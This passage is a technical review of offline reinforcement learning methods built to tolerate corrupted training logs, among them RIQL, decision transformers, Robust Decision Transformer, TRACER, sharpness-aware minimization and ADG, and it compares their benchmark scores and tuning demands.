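Part of RIQL's lead over IQL may have nothing to do with corruption. Yang and colleagues report that RIQL loses 17 percent of its clean performance under random corruption and 22 percent under adversarial corruption. By the rough method used earlier for other algorithms, both figures imply a clean average of about 72, compared with about 63 for IQL. If these estimates are right, about 9 points of RIQL's 16-point lead under random corruption would also exist on clean data. RIQL's gains with randomly corrupted states and actions are no larger than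 those 9 points, but its gains with corrupted next states are far larger. The estimates would be easy to check, because Yang and colleagues' published code can train both algorithms on clean data.

RIQL adds little to training time. On Hopper, 1,000 training steps take 9.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for IQL, so the full 3 million steps take about 7.7 hours instead of 7.3. RIQL's scores also stay fairly stable late in training, while some of the other algorithms' scores fall sharply. This is useful because someone without a simulator cannot tell when to stop training.

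### What each change contributes

Yang and colleagues removed one change at a time and retrained RIQL on the medium-replay data for Walker2d and Hopper. They first corrupted all four elements at a rate of 0.2 each. Every removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it the most. They then repeated the test with one kind of corruption at a time:

| Change | Where it helps most |
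|---|---|
| Normalization | All four kinds of corruption |
| Quantile of K critics | States and actions |
| Huber loss | Rewards and next states |

The result for the quantile is unexpected because the quantile was introduced to replace the minimum of two critics, which fails under next-state corruption. The version without the quantile goes back to the minimum but keeps the Huber loss. That loss may already prevent most of the extreme estimates that make the minimum dangerous, leaving less for the quantile to fix. Adding the quantile to IQL without the Huber loss would show whether it can stop the collapse by itself.

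### The tuning problem

Yang and colleagues chose K, α and the Huber parameter δ separately for each robot and each kind of corruption, from two values of K, three of α and four of δ. The 12 random tests on medium-replay data use nine of the 24 possible combinations. IQL, by contrast, used the same τ and β throughout.

A practitioner usually couldn't tune RIQL this way, because it requires knowing which part of the log is corrupted and having a clean simulator in which to compare the resulting policies. Offline learning is most useful when no such simulator exists.

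Choosing the best of many settings can also inflate the reported score if the same runs are used for choosing and reporting. Suppose all 24 combinations are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 3 points. The highest-scoring one would then appear about 6 points better than it is. That would match RIQL's whole gain under random state corruption, but it could not explain a 39-point gain under next-state corruption.

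When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four elements at a rate of 0.2, α = 0.1 worked best on Walker2d and Hopper, and K = 5 and δ = 1 were best or nearly best. Someone who suspects several kinds of corruption could start from these values. RIQL also clearly outperformed the other algorithms in tests with mixed corruption at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, including when the corruption scale was doubled.

Most of the published scores, however, come from other values. Only 4 of the 24 main tests on medium-replay data use K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 together, and all four involve adversarial corruption. These values also carry over poorly to AntMaze, where 14 of the 16 tests use K = 3. Running the main tests with one fixed combination would show how much RIQL depends on tuning, but Yang and colleagues do not report such results.

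Yang and colleagues found that RIQL was more stable and needed less tuning with a Gaussian policy than with the deterministic policy used for the main results, which outputs a single action for each state. However, the deterministic policy could do better on average at higher corruption rates.

### Later runs of RIQL

Xu and Chen report a score of 26.0 for RIQL on HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states, close to the original 27.3. The results from He and colleagues don't show how RIQL would do without tuning, because they reran the official code with the published offline settings.

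Xu and colleagues obtained lower scores for RIQL on the full robot datasets than those in the original benchmark. With random state corruption, RIQL scored 19.9 on HalfCheetah and 34.0 on Hopper, against 27.3 and 62.4 in the original. Based on its learning curve under action corruption, they suggest that RIQL may need longer training on full datasets. They found 1,000 epochs sufficient for their smaller datasets, while Yang and colleagues trained for 3,000. The way Xu and colleagues store trajectories also puts false states into more transitions, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they failed to reproduce the original results.

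The least favorable results for RIQL come from a separate group at the University of Science and Technology of China. In *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) corrupted all four elements of the medium-replay data at a rate of 0.3 each. RIQL averaged 20.3 across random and adversarial corruption, compared with 18.3 for IQL and 16.0 for BC. It did better than IQL in four of the six tests but worse on Walker2d with adversarial corruption, where it scored 9.2 compared with IQL's 16.6.

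Results on Hopper suggest that RIQL's advantage depends heavily on the corruption rate. With random corruption of all four elements, RIQL scored 43.9 at a rate of 0.1, 55.9 at 0.2 and only 22.5 at 0.3. The increase from 0.1 to 0.2 is probably noise, since the 0.1 result has a standard error of about 10. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces the share of fully intact transitions from 41 to 24 percent. On two medium AntMaze datasets with mixed corruption at a rate of 0.2, both RIQL and IQL scored zero.

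Yang, Wang and colleagues, who present a competing algorithm, do not list the values of K, α and δ they used for RIQL in these mixed tests, so poorly chosen settings could account for some of the low scores. A user whose log contains an unknown mixture of errors would also struggle to choose these values.

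## Decision transformers trained on corrupted trajectories

The decision transformer has no critic, so a false state cannot spread errors through value targets. Like behavior cloning (BC), it learns to predict the logged actions, but its inputs also include the recent history and the return earned over the rest of the episode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to language modeling, with the trajectory as the sentence and the desired return as the prompt.

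### How a decision transformer works

The return-to-go at step t is the sum of the current reward and all later ones, without a discount:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A decision transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, three for each step of a trajectory: the return-to-go Rₜ, the state sₜ and the action aₜ, in that order. A separate linear layer for each kind of token turns it into a vector, called an embedding. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the time step. The context window is the number of steps the network receives at once. Xu and colleagues use 20 steps, or 60 tokens.

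To predict aₜ, the network uses the earlier steps in the window together with Rₜ and sₜ. Training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and logged actions, averaged over the K steps of the window:

(1/K) × Σ ‖predicted aₜ − aₜ‖²

In the four-state example, an episode that runs from A to D earns 10, so all its steps have a return-to-go of 10. In an episode that moves between A and B and then stops, the return-to-go is 0. After training, when a user requests a return of 10, the network outputs the actions that came before such returns in the log. The program subtracts each reward from the requested return as the agent earns it.

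### Corrupted rewards and the return-to-go

Random reward corruption has a small effect on the return-to-go of a long, successful episode. At c = 0.3, about 300 of the rewards in a 1,000-step episode are false, each drawn uniformly from −30 to 30. Each draw has a variance of 60²/12 = 300 and a standard deviation of about 17, more than five times the expert's average reward on Hopper. But the errors partly cancel when summed. The total of 300 draws has a variance of 90,000 and a standard deviation of 300, less than a tenth of the expert's return of 3,234. Replacing 30 percent of the true rewards also lowers the average return-to-go to 70 percent of its correct value.

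The noise grows with the square root of the number of steps left, while the return grows in direct proportion to it. The return-to-go is therefore less reliable in short episodes and near the end of long ones. These figures assume the expert's rate of about 3.2 per step:

| Steps left | True return-to-go | Average after corruption | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 2,240 | 300 |
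| 200 | 640 | 448 | 134 |
| 10 | 32 | 22 | 30 |

The Hopper medium-replay log has 402,000 transitions in 2,041 trajectories, an average of 197 steps each, so the second row is more typical than the first. If two 200-step episodes have true returns of 600 and 300, corruption makes the worse one appear better about 13 percent of the time. For two 1,000-step episodes with true returns of 3,000 and 1,000, this happens about once in 2,000 cases.

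The decision transformer doesn't seem to need an exact return-to-go at every step. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) moved all of an episode's rewards to its last step, which makes the return-to-go constant throughout the episode. On clean data for the three robots, the decision transformer's average score fell only from 77.5 to 76.6, while CQL's fell from 83.6 to 40.8.

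False rewards can still mislead the transformer by making an ordinary episode look successful, just as luck can in a random environment. Bhargava and colleagues found that CQL did better than the decision transformer when the environment was highly random and the data were poor. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the decision transformer, suggested giving the transformer a distribution of returns in such cases instead of a single return.

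On AntMaze, the reward noise overwhelms the return-to-go. At c = 0.2, the sum of the false rewards over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 245, while reaching the goal earns 1. The decision transformer scored zero in all 16 of Yang and colleagues' AntMaze tests, including those with correct rewards. Corruption may not be the main cause, since a good AntMaze policy has to join pieces of different trajectories and the decision transformer has no value target to connect them. A score on clean data would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

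### Scores for each component

Yang and colleagues tested the decision transformer as an additional baseline on the full medium-replay data. These are averages over the three robots:

| Algorithm and corruption | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer, random | 51.1 | 20.7 | 60.9 |
| RIQL, random | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 |
| BC, random | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| Decision transformer, adversarial | 50.2 | 13.4 | 56.8 |
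| RIQL, adversarial | 52.2 | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| BC, adversarial | 22.9 | 11.6 | 23.8 |

With randomly corrupted states, the decision transformer beats RIQL by almost 12 points. Corrupted actions hurt it most, which makes sense because the logged action is the label it learns to reproduce. Bhargava and colleagues report that their own version averages 65.2 on clean medium-replay data. The averages under random corruption are lower than that by about 4 points for rewards, 14 for states and 45 for actions, though the two papers may have used different settings.

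RIQL has a higher average score than the decision transformer under both random corruption (60.0 against 46.0) and adversarial corruption (56.2 against 42.7). These published averages count the decision transformer's score under state corruption twice, because a trajectory has no separate next state to corrupt. Without next-state corruption, the averages under random corruption are 60.9 for RIQL and 44.2 for the decision transformer.

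The role of actions as labels does not fully explain the low score of 20.7. BC copies the same false labels and scores 25.7, and random errors in labels should mostly average out. Xu and colleagues also obtained a very different result when they trained a decision transformer on the full datasets with the same kind of random action corruption:

| Robot | Yang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
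| HalfCheetah | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Walker2d | 10.3 | 59.0 |
| Hopper | 15.5 | 63.2 |
| Average (arithmetic) | 20.7 | 52.4 |

BC scored almost the same in both papers (25.7 and 25.0), so the difference probably comes from how each group trained the transformer. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps, while Yang and colleagues trained their baselines, apparently including this one, for 3 million. A large network that trains for long enough can memorize individual false labels instead of averaging them. Memorized errors would do less harm on HalfCheetah, where the logged episodes all last about 1,000 steps, than on Hopper and Walker2d, where a bad action can end an episode early. Testing the policy at several points during training would show whether this is the cause.

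In the later full-data run, corrupting states did the most damage, with an average score of 42.1 compared with 52.4 for actions and 52.3 for rewards. The evidence that actions are the main weakness is stronger for adversarial corruption, whose errors don't cancel out. On Xu and colleagues' smaller datasets, the decision transformer averaged 22.1 with adversarially corrupted actions, 48.4 with states and 54.7 with rewards.

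### Whether history protects against corrupted states

Yang and colleagues attribute the decision transformer's tolerance of corrupted states to its use of earlier states and actions. Suppose a trajectory runs through states A, B, C and D, and corruption replaces B with X in the dataset. Behavior cloning has to learn the action "forward" from X alone. A decision transformer also receives A and the action taken in A, so it can predict "forward" without relying much on X.

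Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the context length while keeping the network size fixed. Longer histories helped on the Kitchen tasks, but the trend was different on the three robots. Removing the return-to-go mattered less on Kitchen than on the robots. Xu and colleagues suggest that the return-to-go is less informative on Kitchen because rewards there are rare, so the network has to use history instead.

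These results support the explanation for Kitchen but not for the robots, where Yang and colleagues got their evidence. On the robots, the lack of a critic may be enough to explain most of the tolerance, because BC has neither a critic nor a history and random state corruption lowers its average score by only about 10 percent.

Comparing the decision transformer with BC on Kitchen gives a rough measure of what history adds, because the return-to-go matters less there. With randomly corrupted states, the decision transformer averages 33.3 and BC 16.8. With corrupted actions, they average 23.1 and 22.8. History therefore seems to help when the input states are corrupted, but not when the actions used as labels are. Network size may also contribute, since adding transformer blocks improved scores on both Kitchen and the robots.

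History helps a decision transformer only if the trajectory is complete. Liu and colleagues found that these models fail when deleting corrupted steps leaves gaps in the sequence. Deleting bad records therefore suits a sequence model less well than an algorithm that trains on separate transitions.

### How dataset size changes the ranking

Xu and colleagues' main experiments use 10 percent of the trajectories from the robot medium-replay data, 1 percent from the Adroit expert data, and all of the Kitchen data. Each Adroit sample has 10,000 transitions in 50 trajectories. The table shows scores under random corruption, averaged over tests with corrupted states, actions and rewards. The first three columns of scores are calculated averages.

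| Algorithm | Robots (10%) | Kitchen (all) | Adroit (1%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 9.1 | 25.3 | 58.9 | 31.1 |
| CQL | 7.9 | 3.6 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| RIQL | 13.7 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 29.3 |
| Decision transformer | 21.2 | 33.6 | 80.6 | 45.1 |

The decision transformer beats RIQL by 16 points overall, but most of the lead comes from Adroit, and RIQL is slightly ahead on Kitchen. The Adroit data consist of expert behavior, so an algorithm can do well there by imitation alone. Even BC beats RIQL by 20 points on Adroit. The overall average therefore depends on the quality of the data as well as the quantity.

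The robots provide a better test of size because Xu and colleagues also trained on their full medium-replay datasets:

| Algorithm | 10% of the data | All the data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 9.1 | 26.6 | 17.5 |
| CQL | 7.9 | 31.0 | 23.1 |
| RIQL | 13.7 | 47.0 | 33.3 |
| Decision transformer | 21.2 | 48.9 | 27.7 |

RIQL gains the most from additional data and nearly matches the decision transformer on the larger datasets. The tests used 20 and 50 percent of the robot data and 5 and 10 percent of the Adroit data, and every method improved with more data.

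On the full data, the decision transformer beats RIQL only when states are corrupted, by 42.1 to 22.7. RIQL leads with corrupted actions (57.8 to 52.4) and corrupted rewards (60.4 to 52.3). Storing the data as trajectories makes the state test harder for RIQL than it was in the 2023 benchmark, and RIQL may also have needed more training. The decision transformer's near-tie with RIQL across the three tests is therefore not directly comparable to its 14-point loss in the benchmark.

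The decision transformer doesn't always have an advantage on small datasets. Xu and colleagues also tested 2 percent samples of the robots' medium and expert data, each with about 20,000 transitions. RIQL and the decision transformer nearly tied on the medium data, at 35.1 and 34.8. On the expert data, the decision transformer led by 32.3 to 27.6.

Bhargava and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about clean data. They sorted trajectories by return and trained on the best ones. CQL reached its highest score with about 5 percent of the data, while the decision transformer needed about 20 percent. Adding worse trajectories sometimes lowered CQL's scores but never lowered the decision transformer's.

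To reduce the data, Bhargava and colleagues keep the best clean trajectories, while Xu and colleagues choose trajectories at random and then corrupt them. The difference in results may not come from the corruption. CQL scores about zero on the small Adroit datasets no matter which component is corrupted, so it might also fail on them without corruption. Scores on clean versions of the same small datasets would separate the effects of size and corruption, but Xu and colleagues' main tables do not include them.

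### The three parts of Robust Decision Transformer

Xu and colleagues developed Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) to reduce the harm from corrupted inputs and labels. RDT predicts each step's reward as well as its action, and adds embedding dropout, Gaussian weighting and iterative data correction.

Embedding dropout randomly sets some numbers in each token's embedding to zero during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one feature, which may be corrupted. Xu and colleagues use a dropout probability of 0.2 for the robots and 0.1 for Kitchen and Adroit. In their tests, moderate dropout helped, but a probability of 0.5 or more could lower performance.

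Under state corruption, embedding dropout worked better than removing whole states or individual state features. Removing whole states is the approach of DeFog, an earlier variant of the decision transformer by Hu and colleagues (2023), designed for agents that sometimes miss an observation. This approach discards correct information, which is already scarcer in a corrupted dataset. False observations are also harder to recognize than missing ones because they look like any other record.

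On the small datasets, DeFog averaged 38.1 under random corruption and 31.9 under adversarial corruption, below the decision transformer's 45.1 and 41.7. Under random corruption, DeFog scored 79.1 on Adroit, close to the decision transformer's 80.6, but only 18.8 on Kitchen.

Gaussian weighting gives less influence to labels that the network predicts badly. If δ is the distance between the predicted and logged action, the weight is:

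w = exp(−βδ²)

The weight multiplies the squared error, and training treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. A label's pull on the prediction is therefore proportional to w × δ. With β = 1, the setting for the robots, the values are as follows:

| Prediction error δ | Weight w | Relative pull w × δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

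With the Huber loss in RIQL, an extreme target keeps a constant influence on training, whereas with Gaussian weighting, a label far from the prediction has almost none. The disadvantage is that Gaussian weighting can suppress correct but unusual actions along with false ones. The effect depends strongly on β, which is 30 for Kitchen. At that value, an error of 0.2 lowers the weight to 0.30, and an error of 1 makes it practically zero. If the formula applies exactly as printed, the network can learn only if its early predictions are already fairly accurate.

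RDT applies the same weighting to its reward predictions, with a separate β. The weighting alone has a limited effect on a simpler policy. When Xu and colleagues added it to BC, the average on the small datasets rose from 31.1 to 33.7 under random corruption and from 25.5 to 27.7 under adversarial corruption.

Iterative correction goes further by changing the dataset. During training, RDT keeps track of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its prediction errors. Halfway through, after 50 of 100 epochs, it starts to calculate a z-score for each label:

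z = (δ − μ) / σ

RDT permanently replaces a logged action or reward with its own prediction if the prediction error's z-score is above a threshold ζ, usually 5 or 6. For example, if action prediction errors have mean μ = 0.2 and standard deviation σ = 0.1, and ζ = 6, RDT replaces any action with an error above 0.8. After correcting a reward, it recalculates the returns-to-go.

This threshold is very strict for a log in which 30 percent of the labels are false. If μ and σ describe the whole dataset, the first pass can replace at most 2.7 percent of the labels, because in any distribution no more than that share of values can lie six or more standard deviations above the mean. Later passes can replace more, because each correction reduces σ. The code may use a looser test, since the paper's printed condition is z > ζσ. In the example, that condition would replace actions with errors above 0.26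 instead of 0.8.

Xu and colleagues report that the corrected actions moved close to the originals over time. By the 50th epoch, 80 to 90 percent of the actions that the test flagged were corrupt. The rest were correct actions, which RDT would overwrite with its own predictions. These figures do not measure how many corrupt actions the test missed.

### What Robust Decision Transformer gains

RDT had the highest score in 24 of 27 tests with random corruption on the small datasets. Each cell below shows the decision transformer's average before the arrow and RDT's after it:

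| Corruption | State | Action | Reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.0 → 53.6 | 38.5 → 56.3 | 50.9 → 63.5 | 45.1 → 57.8 |
| Adversarial | 48.4 → 56.0 | 22.1 → 45.3 | 54.7 → 61.5 | 41.7 → 54.3 |

The largest gains are with corrupted actions, which both Gaussian weighting and iterative correction address directly. On the full robot data, the improvement is much smaller, from 48.9 to 53.3. RIQL still scores higher than RDT on this data with corrupted actions (57.8 versus 54.0) and slightly higher with corrupted rewards.

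RDT takes only slightly longer to train than the decision transformer. On the full Walker2d dataset, RDT trains in about 1.28 hours, compared with 1.22 for the decision transformer and 4.14 for RIQL. An epoch of RDT takes about three times as long as an epoch of RIQL, but Xu and colleagues train RIQL for ten times as many epochs.

The ablations used one dataset each from the robots, Kitchen and Adroit. Xu and colleagues started with a decision transformer that also predicts rewards and added each of three techniques separately. All three helped, and Gaussian weighting helped most, particularly with corrupted rewards, but no single technique matched the full algorithm. Predicting rewards without the other techniques helped with corrupted states and actions on some tasks but did poorly when the rewards were corrupted.

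RDT also did better than the decision transformer in two simulations based on other kinds of data. In a financial trading task, its average return was about 20 percent higher under random corruption (433.5 compared with 361.8). In a task of managing energy storage to smooth electricity demand, the gain was about 5 percent, and DeFog came within 1 percent of RDT.

RDT does not correct states. Xu and colleagues tried training the network to predict them, but this lowered performance on Kitchen and Adroit. A Kitchen state has 60 numbers, compared with 9 for an action, and predicting a state requires modeling how the environment changes. Replacing suspect states with the predictions also lowered performance. RDT's scores still decline when a large share of the states is corrupt.

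Using RDT also requires some knowledge of the corruption. Xu and colleagues correct only actions when actions are corrupt and only rewards when rewards are corrupt. They choose one group of settings for each kind of task and each corrupted component, which requires less tuning than RIQL's separate settings for each robot. A user who doesn't know which component of a log is corrupt would still have to guess which settings to use.

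Tests in which states, actions and rewards are all corrupt give conflicting results. Xu and colleagues report that RDT beat every baseline, with about twice the scores of RIQL and the decision transformer on Kitchen and Adroit under adversarial corruption. Liu and colleagues also found RDT ahead under random corruption, where it averaged 51.8 over 12 tasks and the decision transformer 32.7. But under adversarial corruption, RDT averaged 41.7 and the decision transformer 47.8. About two-thirds of that gap comes from one Adroit task, moving a ball, where RDT scored 4.7 and the decision transformer 54.5. The two methods tied on Kitchen.

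The papers share three authors, Jiawei Xu, Rui Yang and Baoxiang Wang, but neither explains the discrepancy. The results for random state corruption can't help resolve it, because the scores Liu and colleagues report for the decision transformer and RDT match those of Xu and colleagues exactly and were probably copied from the earlier paper.

### Transformer policies with a critic

Yang and colleagues suggested adding trajectory history to RIQL, and Xu and colleagues later tried it. They kept the critics in RIQL and UWMSG, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble method, but replaced the policy networks with RDT's transformer.

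The change improved RIQL considerably, especially on Adroit, but did not help UWMSG. Neither modified algorithm outperformed RDT. The difference fits how the two policies learn. RIQL's policy imitates logged actions, so a better imitator can help even if some of the critic's weights are wrong. UWMSG's policy maximizes the critic's estimates, so a more capable network can still choose bad actions when those estimates are wrong. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute UWMSG's result to the difficulty of learning Q-values.

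RIQL's improvement suggests that its low scores on Adroit come partly from its small policy network, not only from its critic. The new policy takes a longer history as input and has a different architecture, so the test doesn't show which change helps. Giving the transformer a context window of one step would separate the two effects.

There is less evidence about diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample. Houssaini and colleagues tested newer generative policies in 2026, but their data were probably accurate records of random actions. Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model to detect false states and found that, with the standard loss, it soon overfitted the corrupted part of the data. A diffusion policy trained on false actions could overfit them in the same way, but their experiment did not test one.

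## Methods that down-weight or repair suspect data

The Huber loss in RIQL limits the harm from large errors without identifying which records are false. UWMSG and Robust Decision Transformer give less weight to records that look wrong, and Robust Decision Transformer also overwrites some of them. Among later methods, TRACER (2024) lowers the weight of records with uncertain values, and ADG (2025) repairs the log before training begins. Xu and Chen applied sharpness-aware minimization to this problem in 2025. It changes the optimizer rather than the records, so that the value network's estimates are less likely to change sharply near false records.

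### How TRACER weights records

TRACER, from Yang, Wang and colleagues, keeps RIQL's weighted imitation, Huber loss and quantile of several critics, but each critic outputs a distribution of possible returns instead of one number. The critic, D(s, a, r), also takes the reward as an input. It represents the distribution by 32 sampled values, which training moves toward r + γZ(s'), where Z is a similar distribution for states.

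The Bayesian part of TRACER treats the logged elements as evidence about this distribution. Exact Bayesian inference is impractical for a deep network, so TRACER uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as closely as it can. This adds three small networks that predict a record's state, action and reward, each from the record's value distribution and its other elements. One loss trains each prediction to match the logged element. Another trains the critic to give nearly the same distribution when the prediction replaces the logged element, so the critic's estimate should depend less on a single entry that is inconsistent with the rest of the record. The next state has no such network and affects the critic mainly through the value target.

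TRACER multiplies these added losses by 1/exp(H). H is an estimate of the distribution's entropy, which measures how spread out it is:

H = −Σ pₙ · ΔDₙ · log pₙ

ΔDₙ is the gap between two neighboring sampled values, and pₙ is the probability between them. A true entropy would use the density, pₙ/ΔDₙ, instead of pₙ. With 32 evenly spaced samples, the printed formula equals about 0.11 times the difference between the highest and lowest values.

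Yang, Wang and colleagues then divide H by the average value in the batch. If their code follows the paper, the weighting is mild. In a batch with an average value of 100, a record whose values span 20 gets a weight of 0.98, and one whose values span 200 gets 0.81. The method as printed also doesn't apply the weight to the main value target or to the policy, so the policy still imitates the actions in suspect records.

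### Whether corrupted records have higher entropy

False records should widen the distribution because they conflict with similar true ones. In the earlier four-state example, the step from B to C has a target of 8.1 in correct records and −81 in records with a false next state, so the distribution has to cover both. It also widens for the correct records, because the critic doesn't take the next state as an input and cannot separate the two groups. A false state, action or reward does change the critic's input, so the critic can give that record its own wider distribution.

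To test the idea, Yang, Wang and colleagues labeled the corrupted records but hid the labels from the algorithm. Every 50 epochs, they drew 500 batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records and counted how often the corrupted half had the higher average entropy. That share tended to rise during training, with large swings. Corrupted records also tended to have higher entropy when they switched off the entropy weights.

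Averaging over 32 records makes a small difference in entropy much easier to see than it is between single records. Suppose entropy is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and the corrupted average is half a standard deviation higher. The corrupted half would then have the higher average in about 98 percent of batches, but a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 64 percent of the time. The test supports down-weighting on average but does not show that TRACER can pick out individual false records.

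### TRACER's scores

TRACER scores slightly higher than RIQL in tests with one kind of corruption at a time. Each cell shows RIQL's average over the three robots before the arrow and TRACER's after it. The component averages are arithmetic means.

| Corruption | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.4 → 43.2 | 72.7 → 74.1 | 70.5 → 70.4 | 57.6 → 56.5 | 60.0 → 61.1 |
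| Adversarial | 52.2 → 57.1 | 53.8 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 65.0 | 54.0 → 53.8 | 56.2 → 58.1 |

The gains come from the tests with corrupted states and actions. The lack of a gain with corrupted next states fits the explanation above, since the entropy cannot separate true and false next states. The result for rewards fits less well, because the critic does take the reward as an input. Yang, Wang and colleagues write that TRACER outperforms RIQL in 18 of the 24 tests, but two of those 18 are ties.

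TRACER's advantage is larger when all four elements are corrupt. At a rate of 0.3 per element, it averages 24.5 across random and adversarial corruption, compared with 20.3 for RIQL and 18.3 for IQL. On Hopper, its lead over RIQL is widest at the lowest corruption rate, 0.1, where TRACER scores 79.6 and RIQL scores 43.9. At 0.3, the scores are 28.8 and 22.5.

TRACER's largest gains are on medium-expert data with all four elements randomly corrupted, where it scores 55.5 on Hopper and 47.0 on Walker2d, compared with 3.9 and 23.6 for RIQL. On two medium AntMaze datasets, TRACER reaches the goal in about 7 percent of attempts, while RIQL and IQL never reach it.

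Some of TRACER's improvement could come from learning a distribution of values rather than from its Bayesian losses. Yang, Wang and colleagues checked this by adding a distributional critic to RIQL. TRACER still outperformed it, but they ran this comparison only on Walker2d with random corruption of all four elements. TRACER takes 19.4 seconds per 1,000 training steps, about twice as long as RIQL.

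### Sharpness-aware minimization

Ordinary training looks for network parameters with a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer from 2020, looks for parameters whose neighbors also have a low loss. It updates the parameters θ in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss and move uphill by a distance ρ, to θ' = θ + ρ · g/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at θ', then use it to update the original θ.

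Suppose the loss has two valleys. The first has a minimum of 0, and the loss rises as 10x² with distance x from the bottom. The second has a minimum of 0.2, and the loss rises as 0.1x². An ordinary optimizer that could compare the two would choose the first. With ρ = 0.5, the highest loss within ρ of the minimum is 2.5 in the first valley and 0.225 in the second, so SAM favors the second.

Xu and Chen argue that corruption creates sharp minima and that a network in a sharp minimum makes large value errors when its input changes slightly. They trained two IQL agents on HalfCheetah data with randomly corrupted states, one with SAM and one without, and plotted the reward surface around each trained agent. The surface had steep peaks and valleys without SAM and was smoother with it. The plots don't show that corruption caused the peaks, because both agents learned from the same corrupted data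 and there was no agent trained on clean data for comparison. The plots also show reward rather than the loss that SAM flattens.

Xu and Chen apply SAM only to the V network, based on a test with RIQL on HalfCheetah. Applying it to V alone raised the average over four values of ρ from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying it only to the policy or only to the Q-networks lowered it to about 23.

They then added SAM to IQL and RIQL on the medium-replay data, with three seeds per test. "Mixed" here means corrupted states, actions and rewards. The table shows calculated averages over the three robots, without SAM before the arrow and with it after:

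| Algorithm and corruption | State | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random | 34.7 → 46.1 | 34.2 → 42.7 |
| IQL, adversarial | 31.1 → 43.8 | 13.8 → 28.2 |
| RIQL, random | 33.5 → 39.3 | 34.4 → 39.7 |
| RIQL, adversarial | 43.2 → 50.4 | 33.2 → 29.7 |

SAM improves IQL in all 12 tests behind these averages but makes RIQL worse in 4 of its 12. Xu and Chen's statement that SAM helps consistently is therefore true only for IQL. Almost half of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption comes from one Hopper test, where its score rises from 16.3 to 55.3 ± 27.9. That test used only three seeds, so one or two successful runs could account for most of the gain.

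On HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states, SAM raises IQL's score from 21.0 to 33.3, about the same as BC's 33.4 in the 2023 benchmark. The size of this gain is uncertain because two other tables in the same paper give 30.3 for what appears to be the same test. SAM raised the score at every corruption level Xu and Chen tried on this robot, by between 2 and 9 points.

### Repairing the log with a diffusion model

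ADG, from Liu and colleagues, changes only the dataset, so any offline algorithm can train on the result. It uses two diffusion models, a detector that finds suspect records and a denoiser that replaces them. Diffusion models learn to remove noise that the experimenters add to the data in stages, and ADG uses 100 stages.

The detector learns from a log that contains false records, and a standard diffusion model soon overfits them. ADG avoids this by training the detector only on heavily noised data, from stage 30 onward. If ᾱ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains, the added noise has a variance of 1 − ᾱ, and corruption adds ᾱι², where ι is the size of the record's error. For the benchmark's random noise, ι² is about 1/3. When ᾱ is 0.9, the total noise variance is 0.1 for a clean record and 0.4 for a corrupted one. When ᾱ is 0.2, they are 0.80 and 0.87, so the corruption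 makes little difference to what the detector learns.

ADG then processes the log as follows:

1. The detector receives a window of 11 consecutive steps and predicts the noise in the middle one.
2. ADG squares the size of that prediction and rescales the results for the whole log to lie between 0 and 1. It flags every step with a score above the threshold ζ = 0.20.
3. The denoiser trains on the steps that ADG did not flag.
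4. For each flagged step, the denoiser removes noise from the window, and ADG replaces only the middle step with the result.

The neighboring steps are essential because a false state often shows up as a jump in an otherwise smooth trajectory. Detection and repair were much worse when the models received one step at a time, improved as the window grew to 7 steps, and then leveled off.

These are calculated averages for the full medium-replay datasets, before and after repair:

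| Algorithm | Random, states | Random, mixed | Adversarial, states | Adversarial, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 28.1 → 43.0 | 20.8 → 31.5 | 36.8 → 41.0 | 41.0 → 53.3 |
| RIQL | 22.7 → 44.5 | 18.8 → 33.9 | 28.1 → 40.3 | 31.4 → 44.0 |

Repair helps both algorithms in every column, and plain IQL on repaired data beats RIQL on unrepaired data. But the decision transformer on repaired data scores lower than Robust Decision Transformer on unrepaired data, averaging 41.0 against 51.8 over all 12 robot, Kitchen and Adroit tasks with randomly corrupted states, actions and rewards.

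Deleting flagged steps is simpler than repairing them, but it did not consistently help IQL or RIQL. Repair also worked better than deletion when Liu and colleagues used the true labels to delete the corrupted steps the detector had missed. A stricter threshold of 0.10 did not improve deletion either, possibly because it removed too much correct data.

ADG can also fill in missing entries. After Liu and colleagues set 30 percent of the actions to zero, the average score on the three robots fell from 60.2 to 8.3, and repairing the data with ADG raised it to 36.5. The whole process took 0.78 hours on Walker2d, compared with 4.14 hours for training RIQL.

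### What a user has to know in advance

None of these methods takes the corruption rate or a set of clean samples as input, but all have settings that are hard to choose without that information. TRACER's settings vary between tests, and one of them, the Huber threshold κ, can greatly affect its score. On Hopper with adversarial reward corruption, Yang, Wang and colleagues obtained 82.2 with κ = 0.01 and 51.3 with κ = 1, using two seeds. Xu and Chen set ρ between 0.1 and 1, depending on the algorithm, the robot and whether the corruption was random or adversarial.

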